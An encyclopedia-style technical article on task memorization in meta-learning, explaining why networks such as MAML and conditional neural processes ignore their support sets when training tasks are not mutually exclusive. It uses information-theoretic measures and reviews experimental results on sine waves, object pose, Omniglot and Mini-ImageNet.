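# Task memorization when training tasks are not mutually exclusive

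## Meta-learning and goal-conditioned policies: networks with two inputs

Task memorization is a failure of neural networks that learn many tasks at once. The network solves its training tasks using only its ordinary input and its weights, without using a second input meant to identify the task. It can still perform excellently on the training tasks, but it fails on a new task because the second input is then the only source of the information it needs.

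The standard example comes from *Meta-Learning without Memorization* (Yin, Tucker and colleagues, 2019). A network receives a grey-scale picture of an object on a table and must output the object's angle relative to its reference orientation. The reference is a convention that differs from object to object, so the network cannot infer it from a single picture of an unfamiliar object. It therefore also receives a few pictures of the same object labelled with the correct angles, from which it should infer the reference. But training used only 50 objects, so a network can learn to recognize each one, store its reference orientation in the weights and ignore the labelled pictures. It then does badly on the 15 objects held out for testing.

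Networks of this kind share one form:

output = f(context, query input)

The query input is what the network must answer or act on, here the picture with the unknown angle. The context identifies the task, and here it is the labelled pictures. Rajendran, Irpan and Jang (2020), in *Meta-Learning Requires Meta-Augmentation*, write this as f: ((x_s, y_s), x_q) → ŷ_q, where x_s and y_s are the example inputs and their labels, x_q is the query input and ŷ_q is the prediction. They point out that the context need not be the same type of data as the query input. It can be a goal position for a robot arm, a record of what happened in the last few minutes, or a written instruction such as "put the cup in the sink". A function still fits this form if it ignores the context and its output depends only on the query input.

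### Few-shot learning

Meta-learning means training a network on many tasks so that it can learn a new one quickly. In few-shot learning, the best-studied case, the network learns the new task from a handful of labelled examples. For instance, after training on other kinds of object, it might learn to recognize a Segway from one or two pictures. *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017) describes meta-learning as treating entire tasks as training examples.

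Each task has a small support set of labelled examples, which serve as context, and a small query set of further inputs, whose labels the network must predict. A support set and its query set together form an episode. During meta-training, the training program draws a task, gives the network the support set, measures the error on the query set and adjusts the weights to reduce that error. Meta-testing uses the same kind of episode, but with tasks absent from meta-training, and the network's score is its accuracy on their query sets.

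Ordinary machine learning also holds out some data, but it holds out individual examples. A network that has memorized the 50 training objects can still give correct angles for new pictures of those objects, so a conventional test on new pictures would not reveal the memorization, and a test on new objects is needed.

Classification experiments usually follow the N-way K-shot format, in which each task has N classes and the support set has K labelled examples of each. In 5-way 1-shot classification, the network gets five labelled images, one per class, and must sort the query images into those classes. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. Mini-ImageNet, a common benchmark, has 100 classes of photograph with 600 images each. The labels in each task are the numbers 1 to N, and how the experimenter assigns them to classes strongly affects task memorization. Regression problems such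 as the pose example have no classes, so K-shot means K pairs of an input and its correct output.

### Two meta-learners: MAML and CNP

The experiments on task memorization repeatedly use two methods, one from 2017 and one from 2018. They were chosen to represent two families, one that adapts by gradient descent and one that takes the support set directly as input.

Model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), the method of Finn and colleagues, keeps one shared set of starting weights, θ. When a task arrives, it measures the loss L (the prediction error) of the network f_θ on the support set and takes a gradient step with step size α:

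θ′ = θ − α ∇_θ L_support(f_θ)

The network with the adapted weights θ′ then answers the queries. This adaptation is the inner loop. The outer loop improves the starting point: it adds up the query losses of the adapted networks over a batch of tasks and moves θ so as to reduce the total,

θ ← θ − β ∇_θ Σ L_query(f_θ′),

where β is a second step size. Since θ′ itself depends on θ, the outer step involves a gradient through a gradient, which costs an extra backward pass through the network. MAML may take several inner steps instead of one, and it works for any model that learns by gradient descent.

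A model with a single weight shows what the outer loop optimizes. Suppose the model outputs the number θ whatever its query input, the right answer y is +2 in task A and −2 in task B, the loss is the squared error, and α is 0.25. The gradient is 2(θ − y), so one inner step moves θ halfway to y. If θ starts at 2, the loss after adaptation is 0 on task A and 4 on task B. If θ starts at 0, it moves to 1 on task A and −1 on task B, with a loss of 1 on each. The total falls from 4 to 2, and no other start does better. MAML would therefore learn a θ that solves neither task before adaptation but can be adapted towards either. No single value of θ solves both of these tasks. When such a value does exist, the outer loop can reach it, and the support loss then has little gradient left, so θ′ hardly differs from θ.

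Conditional neural processes (CNP) do without the inner gradient step. As Garnelo, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2018), in *Conditional Neural Processes*, describe them, an encoder network h turns every labelled example into a vector, the model combines these vectors (usually by averaging), and a decoder network g reads the result together with the query input:

r_i = h(x_i, y_i), r = (r_1 + … + r_n)/n, output = g(x, r)

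Averaging makes r independent of the order of the examples and keeps its size the same however many there are. In the curve-fitting experiments of Garnelo and colleagues, r had 128 entries, and the decoder produced a mean as its guess and a variance as a measure of uncertainty. Training draws a function from the family, reveals a random subset of its points, and adjusts both networks to make the correct values at all the points more probable.

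The same paper has an experiment on completing images of handwritten digits. The query input is the position of a pixel, and the context is a set of pixels with known brightness. Given one uninformative black pixel at the edge, the model predicted roughly the average of all digits in the dataset, and as it received more pixels, its predictions approached the actual digit. The position of a pixel doesn't indicate which digit the image shows, so the model has to get that from the context. In the pose problem, however, the query input is a picture of the object, and a sufficiently large network can identify the task from it, so the decoder can reach a low training error without r.

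Later designs replaced the plain average with richer ways of processing the context. *On the Conditioning Consistency Gap in Conditional Neural Processes* (2026) lists attentive, convolutional and transformer-based successors, all of which keep the two inputs.

### Policies, rewards and goals

Reinforcement learning trains a network to serve as a policy, a function that takes the current state of an environment, such as the joint angles of a robot arm and the position of a box, and outputs an action or a probability for each possible action. After every action the environment returns a reward, a number that measures how well things are going. The aim of training is to find a policy that maximizes the expected sum of rewards over an episode, which is one run from an initial state to the end. Later rewards usually count for less.

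A goal-conditioned policy takes a goal g as an additional input and is trained to maximize a different reward function r_g for each goal, whereas an ordinary policy has only one reward function. In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) trained a goal-conditioned policy to push a box across a table with a simulated arm. The goal was a target position for the box, fixed for the whole episode, and the reward was −1 at every step on which the box was not close enough to the target and 0 otherwise. *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026) describes goals as typically a subset of the possible states but sometimes natural language. In the two-input form, the goal is the context and the state is the query input.

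A robot can also learn its policy by imitation. Goal-conditioned imitation learning collects recorded behaviour, labels each recording with a goal and trains the network to predict the recorded action from the state and the goal. This is supervised learning again, with no reward. The goal assigned to a recording need not be the one intended when it was made. Andrychowicz and colleagues used this idea in reinforcement learning by storing each episode a second time under a goal that the arm had actually reached. This is valid because the goal influences the arm's actions but not the physics of the environment.

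In *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023) distinguish multi-task reinforcement learning, which gives the agent a true description of the task, from meta-reinforcement learning, in which the agent must identify the task from its own experience. In their example, a cooking robot in an unfamiliar kitchen has to find out where the pots are. Its context is its past transitions, which record states, actions and rewards. A direct description makes the problem easier only if it is informative. If the description is just a label, such as "task 7", that doesn't relate the task to the others, Beck and colleagues note that generalizing to a label absent from training may be impossible. Failure on a new label therefore doesn't show that the network ignored its context.

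The source of the experience also matters. In online reinforcement learning, the policy collects new data by acting in the environment during training. In offline reinforcement learning, as *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines it, the policy trains on a dataset that some other policy collected beforehand, and does not act until training is over. An offline learner therefore never visits a state to find out what a different goal would have required there. If every recording made in a certain kitchen shows someone opening the fridge, the data contain no examples of other tasks in that kitchen.

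### Measuring what the context supplies

Information theory gives a way to say how much a context could contribute. Its basic quantity is entropy, the average uncertainty about a variable:

H(Y) = Σ p(y) log₂ (1/p(y))

The unit is the bit. Pinkard and Waller (2022), in *A visual introduction to information theory*, explain one bit as the information gained by ruling out half of the probability. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin with two heads has an entropy of 0. Conditional entropy, H(Y|X), is the average uncertainty that remains about Y once X is known. Conditional mutual information is the further reduction that comes from learning C as well:

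I(Y;C|X) = H(Y|X) − H(Y|X,C)

An example with two coins shows how these quantities behave. Let the query input X be one fair coin and the context C another. If C shows heads, the right answer Y is the face that X shows; if C shows tails, Y is the opposite face. Someone who sees only X still has an even chance of being wrong, so H(Y|X) = 1 bit. Someone who sees both coins knows the answer, so H(Y|X,C) = 0 and I(Y;C|X) = 1 bit. But C without X leaves Y at even odds, so I(Y;C) = 0. *Anatomy of a Bit* (2011) uses the same construction, known as exclusive-or, to show that two independent variables can become dependent once a third is known. The measure has to be conditional because a context often gives no information about the answer until it is combined with a query input.

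If the rule is changed so that Y is always the face that X shows, then H(Y|X) = 0 and C contributes 0 bits. In an intermediate case, the rule coin is biased and shows tails only one time in four. H(Y|X) is then about 0.81 bits, and a player who ignores C and always repeats X is right 75% of the time.

The context can never contribute more than the uncertainty that the query input leaves. *The Information Complexity of Decision Trees* (2026) states the general bound, which in the present notation reads

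0 ≤ I(Y;C|X) ≤ min{H(Y|X), H(C|X)}.

The middle term is zero if either entropy is zero. H(Y|X) is zero when the query input determines the answer, and H(C|X) is zero when it determines the context, as when a robot receives the same instruction every time it sees a given kitchen.

The same arithmetic applies to the pose example if angles are rounded to whole degrees. (The entropy of a continuous quantity changes with the unit of measurement, though mutual information does not, as Pinkard and Waller explain.) If a new object's reference orientation is equally likely to be any of 360 directions, a picture alone leaves log₂ 360, or about 8.5 bits, of uncertainty about the angle. One clear labelled picture of the object removes nearly all of it. For the 50 training objects, whose references never change, a picture that identifies the object and shows its position leaves no uncertainty, so the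 labelled pictures add no information.

These figures describe the data. Yin and colleagues describe a network by replacing the right answer Y with the network's output Ŷ and holding the weights θ fixed, which gives I(Ŷ;C|X,θ). This quantity is zero when the network's predictions for a query input don't depend on the support set. For a new object, such a network has about 8.5 bits available in its context, but its output reflects none of them.

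## What makes training tasks mutually exclusive

Yin and colleagues call training tasks mutually exclusive when no single model can solve all of them without the context. In the two-input form, this means no function of the query input alone gives the right answer in every task. Rajendran and colleagues illustrate the definition with two tasks on pictures of cats and dogs. In one task the right output is 0 for a dog and 1 for a cat, and in the other the outputs are swapped. A network that receives only a picture of a dog will be wrong in one of the tasks, whatever it outputs. If both tasks used 0 for dogs and 1 for cats, one function would solve both, and they would not be mutually exclusive.

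### Conflicts between tasks

Suppose each query input in a task has exactly one right answer. Two tasks then conflict only if they share a query input and require different answers to it. If no two tasks conflict, a single function can solve the whole set, because each query input has the same answer in every task that contains it. One conflicting pair makes a set mutually exclusive, and adding more tasks cannot change that, though it can introduce a conflict into a set that had none.

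The number of tasks does not determine whether they are mutually exclusive. The cat-and-dog example has only two tasks, and they are mutually exclusive. Rajendran and colleagues built a set of ten sine waves, each with its own amplitude and phase. Each wave occupies a separate interval of the horizontal axis, with gaps between the intervals. One continuous curve can pass through all ten waves because the position on the axis determines which wave applies. A single function could still solve all the tasks if there were a million such intervals.

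The definition is all or nothing, which limits its use. In a plain-language summary from 2020, Yin and colleagues wrote that the memorization problem will not happen if the training tasks are mutually exclusive. That is reasonable for the cat-and-dog tasks if they come up equally often. But if only one episode in a hundred uses the swapped labels, the tasks still meet the definition, even though a network that ignores the context is right 99% of the time.

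### What the context is worth

The loss function gives a graded measure. Networks that output probabilities usually train on the log loss, which is log₂(1/q) bits when the network gives the right answer a probability of q. The loss is 0 when q is 1, 1 bit when q is 1/2, and grows without limit as q approaches 0.

Take a context-blind model, which receives only the query input. For a query input x, let p(y|x) be how often y is the right answer across all the training tasks, and q(y|x) the probability that the model gives it. The expected loss splits into two parts:

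Σ p(y|x) log₂ (1/q(y|x)) = Σ p(y|x) log₂ (1/p(y|x)) + Σ p(y|x) log₂ (p(y|x)/q(y|x))

The first sum on the right is the entropy of the answer given x, and no model can change it. The other sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between p and q, which is never negative and is zero only if q equals p. The best context-blind model therefore outputs the true frequencies, and its average loss is H(Y|X). The same argument applies to a model that also receives the context, and its lowest possible loss is H(Y|X,C). The context-blind model thus loses

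H(Y|X) − H(Y|X,C) = I(Y;C|X)

bits more per query. Serikbayev, Basit and Shafique (2026), in *From Association to Decision Value*, give this derivation for robot demonstrations. They caution that it is not a theorem about optimization or about networks of finite size. It compares the best possible models, and training may find neither.

The upper limit I(Y;C|X) ≤ H(C|X) holds because, by symmetry, I(Y;C|X) also equals H(C|X) − H(C|X,Y), and H(C|X,Y) cannot be negative. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) applies this limit to robots. If the camera view leaves at most ε bits of uncertainty about the instruction, a policy without the instruction can come within ε bits of the lowest possible loss. *LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) calls the extreme case "information collapse".

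When the context is a support set, H(C|X) is a very loose upper bound on I(Y;C|X), because it includes the uncertainty about which examples were drawn. If the context provides information about the answer only through the task T, then I(Y;C|X) is also at most H(T|X), the uncertainty about the task that remains once the query input is known.

In the cat-and-dog example, one labelled picture reveals which labels apply, so H(Y|X,C) is 0 and the context is worth H(Y|X). If half the tasks have swapped labels, that is 1 bit, and a context-blind model can only guess. If 10% of the tasks have swapped labels, it is

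0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) + 0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) ≈ 0.47 bits,

and a context-blind model can be right 90% of the time. At 1% the worth falls to 0.08 bits, and if no task has swapped labels it is 0.

Context can provide information about the answer without improving accuracy. Suppose that answer A is right 90% of the time overall, and that the context raises this to 100% in half the cases and lowers it to 80% in the rest. The context then provides about 0.11 bits of information, but accuracy doesn't improve because A is the best guess in every case. Measuring in bits still has a principled justification. Jiao, Courtade and colleagues (2014), in *Justification of Logarithmic Loss via the Benefit of Side Information*, require that the measured benefit of the context not increase when answers are merged or relabelled without losing anything relevant to the context. They prove that when there are at least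 three possible answers, conditional mutual information is the only measure of this kind that meets the requirement, up to a constant factor. With two answers, other measures meet it as well.

I(Y;C|X) is also an average over query inputs, so it can be low even when C is decisive for a few of them. Serikbayev and colleagues studied a simulated four-legged robot that had to walk to one of two objects on opposite sides. The runs they recorded for training averaged 6.6 steps. If the goal mattered only for the first turn, it would provide 1 bit there, or about 0.15 bits per step on average. Yet none of the 131 test episodes that began with a wrong command reached the target.

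The same team measured how much information the goal added in each state. They gave the program that produces the demonstrations the same image and action history twice, changing only the goal, with the two goals requiring opposite turns. If the program's first response changed, the goal counted as 1 bit in that state, and otherwise as 0. The average in bits is therefore the share of states in which the response changed. A program that turned the wrong way for both goals would also score 1 bit, so the score measures dependence on the goal, not correctness. The method requires a demonstrator that can act twice from the same state, so it can't be used on a fixed dataset with one instruction per state.

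### Identifiable tasks, determined answers and storable tasks

Mutual exclusivity is easy to confuse with two other properties of a set of tasks. It helps to give each property a name:

- A task is identifiable if the query input reveals which task it belongs to, so that H(T|X) = 0.
- An answer is determined if the query input fixes it whatever the task, so that the context is worth 0 bits.
- Tasks are storable if the network's weights have room for the solutions to all of them.

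Whether training tasks are mutually exclusive depends only on whether the input determines the answer. An input that identifies the task also determines the answer, because a function can look up the task and apply its rule. But an input can determine the answer without identifying the task, as in a version of Omniglot, a dataset of handwritten characters from 50 alphabets. Yin and colleagues used 1,200 of the characters for training. They gave each character one permanent label from 1 to 20, and each task combined one character from each label. With 60 characters per label, there are 60²⁰, or about 10³⁵, possible tasks. A query image shows one character and gives no information about the other 19 in the task, which leaves about 112 bits of uncertainty about the task. But each character's label never changes, so a list of 1,200 labels is enough to solve every task.

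A network can also memorize tasks when the input alone does not determine the answer. The two labellings of cats and dogs take almost no room in the weights, but a network that has stored both still needs the context to choose between them. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, observed this in small transformers trained on Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. Every chain used the same ten states but had its own table of transition probabilities, so the current state alone did not determine the right prediction. When there were few chains, the network stored all the tables and used the preceding sequence to work out which one applied. It failed on new chains, even though its output depended on the context.

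Gibson and colleagues call this behaviour memorization. It is memorization in the sense of storage, but not task memorization as defined here, because the network uses the context. Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, call it task identification. They reserve "task memorization" for networks that perform well on known tasks immediately and don't improve as they receive more examples. Their transformers memorized tasks when there were few training tasks and identified them when there were more. With at least 8,192 training tasks and a large enough network, the transformers could learn new tasks.

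An input can determine its answer even when there are too many tasks for a network to store. Kirsch and colleagues made each task from the same dataset of handwritten digits by multiplying the images by a new random matrix and permuting the labels. Two tasks will practically never contain the same transformed image, so a single function can solve them all. But when they trained networks that received one image and no labelled examples, the number of tasks a network could fit grew only in proportion to its size. Gibson and colleagues also found evidence that, beyond a certain number of chains, their transformer could not reliably store and retrieve them. It relied instead on the transition frequencies in the sequence, which works for new chains too. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports the same shift in behaviour with more varied tasks, including in linear regression.

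### Sine waves, object pose and prescriptions

Yin and colleagues built a simple regression problem in which all three properties hold. Each task is a sine wave with one of 20 amplitudes between 0.1 and 4. The query input is a position u between −5 and 5 together with a list of 20 numbers, all 0 except for a 1 that marks the amplitude. The right answer is the amplitude times sin u, plus a little noise. The list identifies the task, and the weights need to store only 20 amplitudes. The noise keeps H(Y|X) above zero, but the context cannot predict the noise and so still doesn't improve predictions, which is why H(Y|X) alone is not a reliable measure of conflict.

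Without the list, the tasks are mutually exclusive. At u = π/2, the right answer ranges from 0.1 to 4 depending on the task, and the context provides up to log₂ 20, or about 4.3, bits of information about it. At u = 0, every wave passes through zero, so the context provides no information. The tasks therefore conflict more at some query inputs than at others.

The training objects in the pose tasks all look different, so the input identifies the task and therefore determines the answer. Storing the 50 reference orientations to the nearest degree takes only about 425 bits, although recognizing the objects takes more. Tasks built from a million objects would still not be mutually exclusive if the objects all looked different. Their orientations would take about one megabyte to store, and the practical difficulty would be recognizing all the objects. Two identical mugs with different reference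 orientations would make the tasks mutually exclusive.

Medical prescription is a less clear-cut case. Yin and colleagues imagine a system that suggests medication to doctors, with each patient as a separate task. The query input is the patient's symptoms, and the context is the medical history, which records how the patient responded to earlier prescriptions. They consider these tasks not mutually exclusive and warn that a network could memorize information about the training patients' identities and ignore their histories. The designer can't solve this by shuffling labels, which works in image classification, because a random prescription for a given symptom would make no sense.

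Whether the three properties hold depends on the patient data. If "symptoms" means a short list such as fever and cough, many patients share it and can't be identified from it. The symptoms may still determine the answer if everyone who has them should get the same drug. If patients with the same symptoms need different drugs, their tasks conflict, and the set of tasks is mutually exclusive by the strict definition. A longer record with exact age, weight and blood values would probably be unique to each patient, which would remove the conflict from the training data. Storing the records of a few hundred patients would then be easy for a modern network, but storing a whole country's would be much harder.

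### Training tasks and new tasks

I(Y;C|X) depends on which tasks it is averaged over, so it can be near zero on the training tasks but large on new ones. Suppose that certain symptoms call for drug A in 90% of patients and drug B in the other 10%, and that only the medical history shows which. If the query input contains only the symptoms, the history adds 0.47 bits of information about the right drug for both training and new patients. If the input also includes exact ages and blood values that have no bearing on the choice of drug, these details identify each training patient, and the history adds no information on the training data. A new patient's values match no one in the training data, so the history still adds 0.47 bits. According to Yin and colleagues, a system that had memorized its training patients would still reach a baseline accuracy on new ones, but it would do no better than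 ordinary supervised learning on everyone's pooled data.

The sine-wave experiment has the same gap by design. At test time, Yin and colleagues drew the amplitude from the whole range between 0.1 and 4 and marked a random position in the list of 20 numbers. The list had the same format as in training, but now only the labelled examples carried information about the amplitude.

Yin and colleagues state the condition under which memorization does harm as

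I(Y;C|X) ≫ I(Ŷ;C|X,θ).

The left side is how much the context helps on the tasks the network will face, and the right side is how much the network's output Ŷ depends on the context. Both sides can be zero if the tasks in use are the same as the training tasks, and ignoring the context then does no harm. *A Theoretical Framework for Understanding and Building "Any-task inference" Capable Foundation Models* (2026) notes that if the space of possible tasks is finite and fixed, a model can memorize all of them with no risk of generalization error. If tasks vary continuously, as the amplitudes do at test time, practically every new task differs from all the training tasks.

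When the context doesn't help on the training tasks, training doesn't reward a network for using it, but the network may still learn to do so. Rajendran and colleagues divided the Omniglot characters into fixed groups of five with fixed labels, so that the training tasks were not mutually exclusive, and trained MAML on them with one labelled example per character. With early stopping, the network classified characters from new tasks with 98.1% accuracy, compared with 98.7% when the labels changed from task to task. They suggest that a network can learn to adapt even from non-exclusive tasks if there is enough training data.

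## Memorizing the tasks and ignoring the task data

Training tasks that are not mutually exclusive allow a network to ignore its support sets, but they don't reveal whether a particular network does so. Yin and colleagues therefore define memorization by how the trained network behaves. They call it complete when

I(ŷ*; D | x*, θ) = 0.

The left side is the earlier quantity I(Ŷ;C|X,θ) in the paper's notation, where x* is the query input, D is the support set, θ stands for the trained weights, and ŷ* is the network's prediction. It is zero when the support set doesn't affect the prediction.

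### The terms of the definition

The definition uses the prediction ŷ* rather than the correct answer y*, so a network can satisfy it whether its predictions are right or wrong. A network that outputs the same angle for every picture satisfies it, and so does one that has learned all 50 training objects. Memorization in the usual sense also requires a low error on the training tasks.

Conditioning on x* matters because the query and the support set come from the same task. In the sine-wave problem, a network can read the amplitude from the list in the query input. Its predictions will then be larger in tasks where the support labels are larger, even if it never uses the support set. Holding x* fixed removes this correlation. Holding θ fixed similarly excludes the information about the training tasks that is stored in the weights, so the definition counts only information that enters through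 D when the network makes a prediction.

An equivalent form of the definition is

q(ŷ*|x*, θ, D) = q(ŷ*|x*, θ),

where q is the probability of each prediction. The right side is an average over all the support sets that could accompany x*, so the choice of tasks affects the result. Consider a network that always adapts correctly, and give it a picture of a training object. Every support set that accompanies this picture in training shows the same object with the same reference orientation. The network gives the same answer each time, and the mutual information is zero although the network has memorized nothing.

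To tell adaptation from memorization, an experimenter has to pair the same query with support sets that imply different answers. In the pose problem, one could add 40 degrees to every angle in the support set. The network's predictions would then shift by 40 degrees if it adapts, and stay the same if it has memorized its tasks.

Even complete memorization is harmful only if the network will face tasks that require the support set, such as new objects in the pose problem.

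### How MAML and CNP memorize

In both methods, the support set influences the prediction through an intermediate quantity φ, which is the adapted weights in MAML and the averaged vector r in CNP. MAML memorizes when the support set barely changes φ, while CNP memorizes when φ doesn't change the prediction.

Suppose MAML trains the model with a single weight θ on two tasks that both require the answer 2. Once θ reaches 2, the gradient of the support loss is zero, so adaptation leaves the weight unchanged. If a new task requires the answer 6, the gradient is no longer zero, and one inner step moves the weight halfway, to 4, but the prediction is still far off. Yin and colleagues argue that full-sized networks have the same problem. MAML can in principle still use a new task's support set, because it adapts by gradient descent, but a poor starting point can prevent it from generalizing from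 a few examples.

CNP has no such fallback. Its weights stay fixed on a new task, so the support set can affect the prediction only through the decoder's use of r. If the decoder reached a low training error without r, it never learned how to use r, even though the encoder may still put the right information in it.

### Results on sine waves and object pose

The sine-wave experiment shows this difference clearly. When the query input contained only the position, both methods learned the tasks and generalized to new amplitudes. When Yin and colleagues added the amplitude list, with its random mark at test time, the mean squared error on test tasks, averaged over five runs, was:

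| Method | 5 labelled examples | 10 labelled examples |
|---|---|---|
| MAML | 0.46 | 0.13 |
| CNP | 0.91 | 0.92 |

Doubling the number of examples cut MAML's error by more than two thirds and made no difference to CNP's. The random mark determined the shape of CNP's curves, even though the labelled examples were enough to infer the correct amplitude. CNP would have done better by always drawing a wave of average amplitude, which would give an expected error of about 0.7. Yin and colleagues say both methods converge to complete memorization, but also note that MAML uses the support sets of the test tasks. Their description therefore fits MAML's starting weights better than the adapted network.

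The pose problem used 65 objects from ten categories, including aeroplanes and sofas, with 100 pictures of each object in random orientations. The angles were rescaled to run from 0 to 10, so one unit is 36 degrees. Each episode had 15 labelled pictures in the support set and 15 query pictures. On the 15 held-out objects, the mean squared error was 5.39 for MAML and 8.48 for CNP. If the angles are spread evenly, a model that always answers 5 has an expected error of 100/12, or about 8.3, so CNP did no better than a constant guess. MAML's error corresponds to a typical miss of about 84 degrees. An ordinary network trained on all the objects together and then fine-tuned on the support set had an error of 7.33.

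Later experiments suggest that MAML's error depends on more than the tasks. Rajendran and colleagues reran the published code without weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, and the error fell to 3.74. They concluded that the penalty had made the original baseline underfit. Yao, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Generalization in Meta-learning via Task Augmentation*, trained MAML on the same kind of data with 15 labelled pictures and got an error of 2.41, close to the 2.26 that Yin and colleagues had reached with their regularizer. In the same experiments, a variant of MAML that adapts only the last layer had an error of 6.51. The tasks were not mutually exclusive in any of these experiments, so the network and its training settings evidently matter a great deal.

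### Accuracy before adaptation

A simple test for memorization in MAML is to measure the network's accuracy on the training tasks before any inner gradient steps. The network has not yet received a support set, so any success must come from the query input and the weights.

Yin and colleagues applied this test to image classification with permanent labels. They used the 1,200 Omniglot characters described earlier and a similar version of Mini-ImageNet, in which each of the 64 training classes had a fixed label from 1 to 5. The test tasks consisted of new characters or new classes of photograph. For plain MAML, they found:

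| Task format | Training tasks, before adaptation | New tasks, after adaptation | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omniglot, 20-way 1-shot | 99.2% | 7.8% | 5% |
| Omniglot, 20-way 5-shot | 45.1% | 50.7% | 5% |
| Mini-ImageNet, 5-way 1-shot | 99.4% | 26.3% | 20% |
| Mini-ImageNet, 5-way 5-shot | 21.0% | 41.6% | 20% |

After adaptation, accuracy on the training tasks was close to 100%, so adaptation could have added at most 0.8 percentage points in the 1-shot Omniglot experiment. The network labelled almost every training character correctly before adaptation, but its accuracy on new characters was little better than chance. The 1-shot Mini-ImageNet result shows the same pattern. A nearest-neighbour method, which gives a query the label of the most similar support image, scored 41.1% on new Mini-ImageNet tasks, well above MAML's 26.3%.

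In the 5-shot Mini-ImageNet experiment, by contrast, the network was close to chance on its training tasks before adaptation, so it must have used the support sets to get them right. It still reached only 41.6% on new classes, compared with 51.0% for nearest neighbours. Accuracy on new tasks alone would not have shown that task memorization wasn't the problem. In the 5-shot Omniglot experiment, the average of 45.1% has a standard deviation of 38.9 points, so individual runs must have differed widely and the average is a poor summary of them.

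High accuracy on the training tasks before adaptation shows that a network can solve those tasks without their support sets, but the network may still adapt well to a new task with a gradient step. Diagnosing task memorization therefore requires both high accuracy on the training tasks before adaptation and low accuracy on new tasks after it.

Researchers can also make the comparison on new tasks, as Yao and colleagues did with a collection of 4,276 drug assays. Each task was to predict how active chemical compounds are against one target protein. They compared predictions before and after adaptation and took a larger improvement as a sign that the network depended more on the support set. CNP has no inner gradient step, so it has no pre-adaptation predictions to compare, but an experimenter can replace the support set with one that implies different answers and check whether the predictions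 change.

### Ordinary overfitting and learner overfitting

Ordinary overfitting occurs within a task. A network might store the correct angle for each training picture of a chair and then fail on a new picture of the same chair. A network that has memorized the tasks can handle the new picture. Yin and colleagues describe this as memorizing functions rather than labels. So standard remedies for ordinary overfitting did not solve task memorization. Weight decay, for example, only reduced CNP's pose error from 8.48 to 6.86.

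Rajendran and colleagues distinguish task memorization from what they call learner overfitting, in which the network uses the support set successfully on its training tasks but not on new ones. Learner overfitting can happen whether or not the tasks are mutually exclusive. For example, Gibson and colleagues trained transformers on mutually exclusive tasks, and the transformers used their context but failed on new Markov chains.

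Both failures can arise from the same data. Rajendran and colleagues trained MAML on Mini-ImageNet classes in fixed groups of five with fixed labels. In one run, training accuracy was high even before adaptation, which indicates memorization. In another run that differed only in its random seed, training accuracy rose sharply with adaptation, so the network was using the support sets. Both networks did poorly on held-out classes.

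Some methods cannot memorize completely in the sense of the definition. A prototypical network averages the features of each class's support images and assigns the query to the class with the nearest average. Swapping the labels in the support set swaps the network's answers, so its output must depend on that set. Yet after training on the same fixed groups, a prototypical network reached only 32.5% on new Mini-ImageNet classes, slightly more than MAML's 30.2%. Training only required its features to separate the five classes within each group, which may explain why they transferred badly. A method that always uses its context can still learn to use it in a way that works only for the training tasks.

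### Why the Omniglot results differ

Rajendran and colleagues obtained 98.1% on Omniglot, which seems hard to reconcile with the 7.8% that Yin and colleagues obtained. Both groups trained MAML on 1,200 characters with permanent labels and one labelled example per class, but their experiments differed in several ways.

Yin and colleagues put 20 characters in each task, in a new combination each time. Rajendran and colleagues put five characters in each task, always in the same 240 groups. Memorizing the 1,200 labels takes little information in both cases, about 5,200 bits when the labels run from 1 to 20 and about 2,800 bits when they run from 1 to 5.

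The groups also selected their networks differently. Rajendran and colleagues trained for 60,000 steps, measured accuracy on 100 validation characters every 1,000 steps, and tested the most accurate version. This early stopping favours a network that works on new characters, even if further training would have made it worse. Yin and colleagues describe choosing learning rates and other settings by cross-validation, but they don't describe early stopping.

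The number of classes alone cannot explain the gap. Yao and colleagues also trained plain MAML on Omniglot with fixed labels and 20 classes per task, and it classified new characters with 87.4% accuracy from one example per class and 93.5% from five. Other possible causes include early stopping, the network and the inner-loop settings. None of these studies varied them one at a time, so the cause remains unknown. The results do establish that training on non-exclusive tasks makes memorization possible but not inevitable.

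Results on Mini-ImageNet were more consistent. With fixed labels and one example per class, MAML scored 26.3% in Yin and colleagues' experiments, 30.2% in Rajendran and colleagues', and 32.9% in Yao and colleagues'. Rajendran and colleagues used the same early-stopping procedure as on Omniglot, but it didn't prevent the low score. Mini-ImageNet has only 64 training classes, compared with Omniglot's 1,200 characters, which fits their suggestion that a network can learn to adapt from non-exclusive tasks if it has enough data. But photographs are also harder to classify than handwritten characters, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of classes.

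### Context use that appears and fades

Early stopping can prevent memorization only if the network passes through a stage where it uses its context. More recent experiments with transformers have found such a stage. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer on 12,800 character classes, which they made by flipping and rotating Omniglot images. Each class had a permanent label. Each training sequence contained two labelled images and a query from one of the same two classes, so the network could either copy the label from the context or recall it from its weights.

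They used several tests that differed from the training task. One replaced the familiar labels with 0 and 1, so the network could find the answer only in the context. Another swapped the labels of the two context images, so a network using the context would give the swapped label and one using its memory would give the old label. Early in training, the network used the context. Between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, it could use either, but it gradually relied more on memory. By the end, it gave the old label almost every time and could no longer learn new labels from the context.

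The final network had learned to treat the context as a shortlist of two labels and to choose between them from memory. Its accuracy was 98.7% when the correct label was present but attached to the wrong image, and barely exceeded chance when the correct label was absent. This isn't complete memorization, but it is equally useless for learning a new character. Swapping the labels reveals the problem, whereas merely deleting the context would cause a large drop in accuracy and could give the false impression that the network uses the pairing of images and labels.

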